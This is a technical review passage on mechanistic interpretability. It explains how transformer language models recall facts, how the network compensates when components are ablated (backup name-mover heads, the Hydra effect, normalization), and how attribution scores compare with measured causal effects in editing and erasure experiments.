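Recall starts at the last token of the subject, here "Music". Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at that position. Geva and colleagues measured this by using the residual stream to rank vocabulary tokens and calculating what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by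 less than 30%.

Attention then brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. In later layers, attention heads use this information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject over several layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%.

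Attention heads can supply an answer themselves as well as move one produced elsewhere in the model. In 30% of the cases where an attention layer of GPT-2 promoted the answer above every other token, at least one head had weights that linked the subject directly to the answer. A search restricted to MLP neurons can't find these links, which involved 150 heads in total.

The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than MLP layers do.

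Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at what reaches the last position. They found four types of contribution to the answer's logit across 106 prompts in Pythia-2.8b. The table describes them for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". The shares are averages over all prompts and leave out several components that work against the answer.

| Component | What it promotes | Share of the answer's logit |
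|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Words related to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both of the above | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last position | Many countries, with no preference for Italy | 30% |

Most of these contributions don't single out the answer alone. Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when they are irrelevant to the prompt, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote countries whatever the subject. When the model answers "Italy", it does so because both kinds of head promote that answer.

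Chughtai and colleagues also removed each type of contribution from the logits while holding the rest of the model fixed, so later components couldn't respond. They report the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, which the table shows as a geometric mean probability for three of their relations.

| Relation | Intact | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
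|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 24% | 9% | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| Sport played | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Country of a landmark | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |

The model usually needs several routes to give the answer a high probability, so the routes are not interchangeable. Adding up different kinds of evidence in this way differs from degeneracy, in which any one member is enough. It still makes a fact hard to remove by suppressing a few neurons, because weakening one route slightly leaves the others in place.

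However, the probabilities don't show which word replaces the answer. Relation heads and MLP layers raise "Dublin" along with other cities. Without them, "Dublin" might fall behind a word that isn't a city but still rank above the other cities. In that case, the model would have lost information about what kind of answer to give, but not about which city is Ireland's capital.

### What scoring at the answer position misses

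Geva and colleagues' results suggest that scores taken only at the answer position miss an important step, in which early MLP neurons add facts such as "Dublin" at the word "Ireland". Suppressing the selected neurons at every position doesn't solve this problem, because the neurons that matter at "Ireland" may not be among them.

Scores based on direct effects have a similar blind spot, since they miss the query neurons that Yu and Ananiadou look for separately.

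The logit shares from Pythia-2.8b suggest that suppressing every MLP neuron at the last position would still leave roughly 70% of the supporting contributions, which come through attention heads. The suppression experiments in BERT removed only about four neurons.

A neuron at the answer position can also get a high score without carrying any information about Ireland. Suppose that Dublin has a logit of 9, Cork 7 and the word "the" 6, and that a few neurons add 2 to every city. Without those neurons, Dublin drops to 7 and Cork to 5, while "the" stays at 6. Dublin's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.67, so the neurons get a high score. But Dublin is still the top answer, and its lead over Cork hasn't changed. Neurons like these would also explain part of the overlap that Dai and colleagues found between facts with the same relation.

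Geva et al. and Chughtai et al. studied models that pass information only from earlier words to later ones. BERT also passes it from later words to earlier ones, so the word "Ireland" can receive information about the question at an early stage. The routes in BERT may therefore differ, but its attention heads still have to move information about Ireland to the masked position.

### Neurons that serve many facts

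Even if every position is scored, a single neuron may not correspond to a single fact. According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activation across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Gemma-2 2B, for instance, has about 240,000 MLP neurons, but the roughly two trillion tokens it was trained on probably contain far more facts than that.

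A simple model shows what this means for suppression. Let the vector $d$, with length 1, be the pattern for a fact, and suppose that later layers detect the fact by taking the dot product of the activations with $d$. When only this fact is active, the result is 1. If an experimenter sets the neurons in a set $S$ to zero, the result becomes

$$1-\sum_{i\in S}d_i^2$$

If the pattern covers 100 neurons equally, each $d_i^2$ is 0.01, and suppressing four neurons leaves 96% of the signal. If it covers four neurons, suppressing them removes the whole signal. In either case, every other fact whose pattern includes those neurons also loses part of its signal. Superposition therefore makes removal incomplete and imprecise, even when no neuron has a backup.

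### Features as units of erasure

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the patterns themselves are better targets than neurons in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. To ablate a feature, the experimenter computes the features, sets one to zero, converts the rest back into activations and puts those into the model.

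In Gemma-2 models, ablating features of the residual stream after the MLP layers lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, compared with about 45% for knowledge neurons. Ablating a single feature lowered it by about 60%, around three times as much as ablating a single neuron. Features were also more selective, since those linked to five chosen relations were mostly inactive on unrelated facts, while the corresponding neurons were active even when the input contained none of those relations.

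The comparison favors features in some ways. The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, including the attention heads, so a late feature may represent an answer the model has already computed. Removing it blocks the answer but may leave the source of the fact intact. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison for MLP neurons, and removing them still produced a fall of roughly 77%. An autoencoder also doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so putting its output into the model can lower the probability even when no feature is removed.

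Ablating a feature also leaves the model's weights unchanged. For permanent erasure, Chen and colleagues used the autoencoder to work out which MLP neurons a feature involves and set selected output weights to zero. They compared this with zeroing the whole value vectors of knowledge neurons. The targets were 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, which they had first trained the models to recall. Each fact had six wordings. The results are approximate:

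| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts lost, same wording | 80% | 65% |
| Private facts lost, other wordings | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Change in perplexity | 10% | 30% |

Erasing features worked much better than erasing neurons on other wordings, where neuron erasure usually fails. The gap was slightly larger on unrelated questions, but the neuron method did unusually badly there. It left 20% of unrelated answers intact, whereas erasing the neurons for one wording in *Knowledge Localization* left 83–90% intact in LLaMA3-8B. The models had also learned the private facts through brief additional training, which may make them easier to isolate than facts a model has met in many contexts, such as the capital of Ireland.

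Even after features were erased, the models still answered about 20% of the original questions and 30% of the reworded ones. They also got about 30% of unrelated questions wrong. Erasing features worked better than erasing neurons in this experiment, but it didn't remove facts cleanly either.

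## How the rest of the network compensates when a part is removed

An answer can survive the loss of a component because other components were already contributing to it. It can also survive because other components change. Every layer reads the residual stream, so when an experimenter removes one component's output, later layers receive a different input and produce a different output. Compensation, or self-repair, is any such change that offsets part of the damage. (The searches for degenerate knowledge neurons measured only the answer's final probability, so they can't tell these two explanations apart.)

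### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an early example of such compensation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name-mover heads, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

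Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of all three heads with its average over similar sentences about other people. The gap between the two logits shrank by only 5%. When they searched again for heads that directly affected the output, they found new ones and named the eight strongest "backup name-mover heads".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test by setting the three heads to zero. The margin of "Mary" over "John" fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads added directly to the margin. The fourth row below is the remainder after subtracting the contributions of all the heads.

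| Source of the margin | Intact model | Name movers suppressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-mover heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If nothing else had changed, the margin would have fallen to about 0.05, making "John" almost as likely as "Mary". Instead, "Mary" remained about ten times as likely as "John".

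Gong and colleagues attribute the recovery to the eight backup heads, but the other 133 heads contributed slightly more to it. Wang and colleagues call two of those 133 negative name movers because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. These two probably account for much of the change, since they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

To check that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues suppressed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been compensating. The model still clearly preferred "Mary", by a margin of about 1.7, so the three main heads were not necessary for the answer even when the best-known backups could not respond.

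### The Hydra effect on factual prompts

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied the recall of stored facts, using 1,209 prompts such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. The model was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

The researchers measured the direct and total effects of each attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated the direct effect from the layer's own output. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, ran the later layers on the changed input, and recorded how far the logit fell.

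In most layers and on most prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer itself, because later layers made up for the loss. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

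*The Hydra Effect* describes two ways the network compensates for an ablated layer. When attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer than it had before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The second way involves late MLP layers, many of which lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model. After the ablation, they lowered it less. The balance between these mechanisms depended on depth. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, while almost all the response to ablating attention layer 23 came from MLP layers.

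At layer 23, the direct effect removed by ablation explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. Compensation was never complete beyond layer 13, but in the middle layers it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose a middle layer adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin" and an experimenter ablates it. Later layers restore 70% of that, or 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. In the example where Dublin has a logit of 9, Cork 7 and London 6, losing the full 2 would tie Dublin with Cork at a probability of 0.42 each. Losing 0.6 lowers Dublin's probability from 0.84 to 0.75, which still leaves it well ahead. If later layers restore 70%, a layer would have to add more than about 6.7 to Dublin's logit before removing it could put Cork ahead.

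The calculation is only a guide because 70% is an average, and it applies to the top answer's logit relative to the mean logit of the whole vocabulary, not relative to Cork's. If later layers also raise Cork's logit after the ablation, Dublin recovers less than 70% of its lost lead over Cork.

### Normalization, and neurons that oppose a signal

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary text rather than chosen tasks. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If the head's own contribution falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

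They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but its strength varied widely from one token to the next. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted what removing the head would do. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple mechanism, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

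The simpler one is normalization. Before the model computes logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for slightly more. If $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the correct token's logit changes by

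$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

when no other component responds. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The second term is −0.51, but the first is +0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

They estimate that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. To get usable averages, they had to cap the percentage for each token between 0 and 100, so they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the vector on every token they examined, while resampling shortened it on 91%.

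However, this last rescaling does not change which token ranks first, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number (apart from a constant term in some models). If a rival token has a logit of 14.8 in the example above, removing the head leaves the answer behind it at 14.5. Rescaling raises the answer to 14.79 and the rival to 15.10, so the answer is still behind. The final normalization can therefore make an ablation look weaker when experimenters measure logits or probabilities, but not when they measure whether the model's top answer changes. Normalization steps inside the network can affect the top answer, because they alter what later layers compute.

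The other mechanism involves neurons and depends on erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin" and a downstream neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net gain of 0.6. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda call this loss of cancellation anti-erasure. The numbers are the same as in the 70% example, but no component has taken over the head's function.

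A few neurons can do much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers looking for knowledge neurons will usually pass over erasing neurons, because these neurons have negative attribution scores.

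It is unclear why models compensate, since nobody ablates them in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. This training technique switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

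Rushing and Nanda tentatively favor an explanation they call iterative inference, in which many components correct whatever is still wrong with the answer forming in the residual stream. If an earlier head has already made a correction, a later head that could have made it has nothing left to correct. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers do copy names in other kinds of text, and that they also began copying names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. However, some heads with very general functions, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

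### Finding backups that do nothing in the intact model

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, looks for backups that scores from the intact model tend to miss. It starts from a set $S$ of components that the experimenter has already identified. It then ablates each remaining candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

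$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ lists the changes that ablating $u$ causes in all the logits of the intact model, and $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ lists the changes it causes once $S$ is gone. The function $\mathcal E$ measures the size of such a list $v$:

$$\mathcal E(v)=\text{average over prompts of }\sum_t p(t)\,(v_t-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_t p(t)\,v_t$$

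where $p(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. It ignores any shift that is the same for all tokens, since such a shift leaves the probabilities alone.

For example, suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and ablating a head lowers only the logit of "Mary". In the intact model the logit falls by 0.2, so the effect has size 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. With the name movers removed it falls by 1, so the size is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. The head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if its effect is large.

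Gong and colleagues prove that comparing the two conditions can be essential. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are removed, and let $a_b$ be the activation of a backup $b$. Suppose that the answer's logit contains the term

$$q+(1-q)\,a_b$$

and that another component, $n$, has no influence on the output. In the intact model $q=1$, so the term equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Suppressing $b$ changes nothing, and the slope with respect to $a_b$ is zero. Both are also true of $n$. If the two components have the same activation, then no score based on a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model can tell them apart. But when $q=0$ the term equals $a_b$, so suppressing $b$ now removes the whole contribution.

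When $q$ and $a_b$ are 0 or 1, this term behaves just like the earlier toy case $\min(1,a+b)$. As in that case, whole-layer integrated gradients can credit the backup only if it is in the same layer as the primary component.

Wang and colleagues had already listed eight backups for the name movers, so Gong and colleagues could test whether ranking methods would find them. They ranked the 141 heads other than the three name movers. The table gives the AUC of several methods, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one. Guessing would score 0.5.

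| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 0.581 |
| Suppressing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score in the intact model (a variant of AtP) | 0.665 |
| Effect of suppression after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The first row is the closest to the method of Dai and colleagues, and it did little better than chance.

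The result is also specific to the heads removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did about as much damage as the name movers when removed. Starting from those sets, the method recovered the backups with an AUC of only about 0.40, so the backups don't respond to just any disturbance.

Although the method's AUC was 0.941, only four of its top eight heads were among the eight documented backups. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, since holding the method's top eight at their intact outputs removed 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. The method was less successful elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was just 0.12.

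The intact model does provide some information about backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers across prompts, which identified backups with an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. The proof rules out scores computed for each component separately, but a backup may still be detectable because it is active at the same times as the component it backs up.

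### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, by a fixed amount per unit of signal. On this view, an ablation reveals that existing response rather than triggering a reaction to failure.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" and "The capital of Ireland is Cork". The measured outcome was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

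Let a neuron have activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Setting the activation to any value $v$ amounts to a dose $\lambda$ of the difference between them:

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, leaving it at 6 is a dose of +1. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0 and removes any information about which statement the model is reading. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, which gives the model the signal for the false statement. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which does much more than remove the signal and pushes the model toward the wrong verdict. If the activations were 6 and −6, zero ablation would be a dose of 0, and if they were 6 and 5, it would be −11. An experimenter who sets a neuron to zero on many prompts therefore applies a different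 dose on each one.

Ahmad and colleagues searched the models' weights for neurons and attention components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. From these they identified a core of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Setting the core to its value from the partner statement, a dose of −1, removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the verdict margin. But in the three models for which they published separate averages for true and false statements, the average margin still favored the correct verdict for both.

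They then examined components downstream of the core. The contribution $E_r$ of a component $r$ is how much the margin falls when they replace $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement, while holding the core at dose $\lambda$. They describe it with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For example, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a counterweight whose contribution on true statements follows the line $-0.40-0.40\lambda$. It lowers the margin by 0.80 in the intact model, by 0.40 when the core's signal is removed, and by almost nothing when the signal is reversed.

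Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded to the core with slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope doesn't establish that the response is a straight line, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new results considerably better, so the line is a good approximation to a slightly curved response. Beyond −1, the response flattens out and the line no longer predicts it well.

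The weights partly predict how strongly a component responds. Within each model, the size of the slope had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the core's output vector matches the component's input weights. This supports the idea that the relationship is built in. But the same match predicts the component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

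Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to two of the three name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit fitted the line closely, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, was the strongest, with a slope seven times as steep as the next. This is consistent with the large recovery among the "other 133 heads" in the first table, which include that head.

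### Recruited backups or standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues describe compensating components that respond to the main component's signal all the time, whereas an older account describes a backup that stays idle until the main component fails. Removing the main component completely can't distinguish between these accounts, because it only allows a comparison of before and after. Partly reducing its signal by different amounts can. A backup should stay at its usual level until the signal drops below some threshold, whereas components that always respond to the signal should change after even a small reduction.

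Gong and colleagues write about backups being recruited, but their own measurements favor a proportional response. They weakened the three name movers in steps and recorded what happened to the eight documented backups:

| Name movers' output removed | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Margin lost by also ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
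| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The first quarter of the reduction has about the same effect as the last, with no sign of a threshold. But these are averages, which would also rise in a straight line if the backups switched on at a different point for each prompt and those points were spread evenly. Dose curves for individual prompts would show whether this happens. Another test would be to raise the main signal above its normal level. A counterweight's contribution should then fall further, whereas an idle backup has no contribution to reduce. Ahmad and colleagues tested only doses from +1 downward.

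A proportional response would not imply that the compensating components oppose the answer in the intact model. If $q$ takes values between 0 and 1 in the proof by Gong and colleagues, and $a_b=1$, the backup contributes $1-q$, which decreases linearly with $q$ and is zero at $q=1$. A completely dormant backup can therefore follow the law of Ahmad and colleagues, with $\mathrm{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-1$.

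One of the neurons they list comes close to this. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral follows the line $0.095-0.093\lambda$, so it contributes 0.002 in the intact model ($\lambda=1$), 0.095 when the core's signal is removed ($\lambda=0$), and 0.188 when the signal is reversed ($\lambda=-1$). The eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small don't oppose the answer either, since together they add 0.57 to the margin of "Mary" in the intact model.

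"Standing opposition" thus describes negative name movers and erasing neurons well, since they push against the answer in the intact model and push less when the answer's support is removed. It describes the backup heads only in the weaker sense that they add less to the answer when the main signal is strong. Attribution gives opposing components negative scores, so researchers can find them by looking at negative scores, but dormant components score close to zero and look irrelevant.

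### How much of this applies to attributed neurons

None of these experiments suppressed the neurons that an attribution method had selected for one fact and then measured how later layers responded. McGrath and colleagues used facts but ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda, Wang and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues mainly ablated attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on single neurons, but those neurons promote a verdict such as "true" for statements of all kinds and don't store a particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland.

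Whether the results apply to small sets of neurons depends partly on whether compensation has a threshold, which is disputed. If compensation is proportional to the loss, later layers could restore a similar share after four neurons are suppressed as after a layer is ablated. If backups switch on only above a threshold, suppressing four neurons may be too small a change to trigger them. The answer would then survive for other reasons, such as a large lead over alternatives or other neurons that already support it.

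How much later layers can compensate also depends on the depth of the removed part. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons near the top of BERT, where few layers remain to compensate. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of Chinchilla's last layers on the answer is almost entirely direct. Compensation by later layers therefore explains why facts survive ablations in the early and middle layers better than it explains why they survive the suppression of BERT's knowledge neurons.

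The dose axis is also hard to apply to a single fact because it requires a partner prompt, and the result depends heavily on which one the experimenter picks. In the earlier example, where a neuron's activation is 6 on the Irish prompt and 5.8 on the French one, zero ablation would be a dose of −59, far outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line.

Dai and colleagues measured a 29% drop in probability. This is a total effect, so it already includes any compensation, which they did not measure separately. One could measure the compensation by suppressing the same neurons again while holding all later components at the outputs they produce in the intact model, as in the freezing experiments on name movers, and comparing the two drops.

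## Audits that compare attribution with measured causal effect

An attribution score is effectively a prediction of what would happen if someone intervened on the network, so researchers can test it by intervening. Some have compared scores with the success of an edit, some with a location they chose themselves, and some with the damage done by an ablation. Most of these audits concern whole skills, not single facts, and attribution generally does better in them than in the suppression experiments on facts.

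### Tracing a fact and editing it

An early audit concerned causal tracing, which restores internal states after noise has made the model lose the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts where an experimenter can rewrite a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured what share of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer:

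$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.84 to 0.04 and restoring the states raises it to 0.44, the tracing effect is 0.5.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The rewrite score is the gain in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest gain possible. An edit that raises the probability of "Cork" from 0.11 to 0.95 scores 0.84/0.89, or 0.94.

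If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success (the rewrite score) was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

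Those last figures exaggerate the problem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had almost no variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. Repeating the analysis with three more editing methods and four more kinds of edit gives stronger evidence. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was also of little use for the one kind of edit that lowered the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Locating facts by zeroing internal states instead of restoring them did not help either.

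Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 worked on them. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited layer. They raise a similar objection to the experiments of Dai and colleagues and others, which test a location by intervening on it and so can't show whether intervening elsewhere would have worked just as well.

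Niu and colleagues also question the evidence from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had used it to argue that middle MLP layers recall a fact and late attention layers copy it to the output. Niu and colleagues could not distinguish these two stages when they traced grammatical agreement, or for many facts. But they reject the wider conclusion that a better mechanistic understanding may not always help people change a model's behavior. They think the problem is looking only at MLP layers, and that a fuller account that includes attention would help.

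Edit success may be a poor measure of where a model stores a fact. ROME produced the intended answer on the edited prompt in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but the change often did not carry over to related prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Such an edit changes what follows a particular string of words, so there is little reason to expect its success to depend on where the model stores the fact.

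### Sequences planted in known weights

Nobody knows in advance where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training. For the INJ benchmark in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia therefore made a model memorize a new sequence by changing only a small, known set of weights, then checked whether localization methods could find those weights. Their DEL benchmark uses sequences that the model memorized in its original training. It drops out the neurons that a method selects for a sequence and measures how much of that sequence the model can no longer reproduce.

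The two benchmarks ranked five localization methods consistently. Methods adapted from pruning, which looks for parts of a network that can be removed with little loss in performance, did well on both, and every method showed some ability to find the right neurons. However, dropping out the selected neurons often damaged other memorized sequences too. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes this as a sign that the functions of neurons are intertwined.

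The model needs the planted weights to recite the sequence, because they are the only weights that changed and undoing the change restores the original model, which couldn't recite it. A fact learned in ordinary training may not depend on any particular small set of weights in this way. Success on INJ therefore shows that a method can find a confined location if there is one, but not whether a fact such as the capital of Ireland has one. A memorized passage is also an easier target than a fact because it has only one wording.

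### Neurons for whole tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits were necessary for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. The five models had 2 to 4 billion parameters.

The study scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. EAP-IG multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts by a gradient averaged over several points between them. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit backward from layer to layer. For each task, the study kept the neurons that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG left an average of 2,242 neurons per task, about 1% of the model's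 MLP neurons.

They set these neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples, using the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random neurons}-\text{accuracy without selected neurons}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If the intact model gets 80% right, the control 76% and the model without the selected neurons 36%, the necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own neurons are removed than when another task's are. The researchers ran the same tests on attention heads and whole MLP layers, which are larger components.

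| Components and method | Median share of an example's components in the task's set | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The neuron results are far better than any from suppressing single facts. They are based on top answers, include a random control, and show damage mainly on the targeted task. They also vary a lot between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the neurons for addition eliminated all accuracy on that task, but removing those for the Mary and John task changed nothing in any of the five models.

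The role of the selected neurons is less clear. For the science questions, the altered prompt keeps the question but reorders the answer options so that a different letter is correct. Neurons that score highly on this comparison help the model pick the right letter, so a model that fails without them may still contain the scientific knowledge.

The neurons also differ greatly from example to example, as the second column of the table shows. Keeping only neurons that appeared for at least 85% of examples reduced the loss from about 51 percentage points to between 5 and 19. The stricter sets were much smaller, which explains at least part of the reduction, but there is little sign of a small set of neurons on which every example depends.

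The two methods selected mostly different neurons. Their sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index (the share of all selected neurons that both methods selected) of 0.16, though removing either set did about the same damage.

### Rankings that disagree

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking what they call neuron rows. A row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer. Many of these rows are therefore not MLP neurons. They zeroed each method's lowest-ranked rows and, separately, its highest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With a good ranking, perplexity should rise little when the lowest-ranked rows are zeroed and a lot when the highest-ranked rows are.

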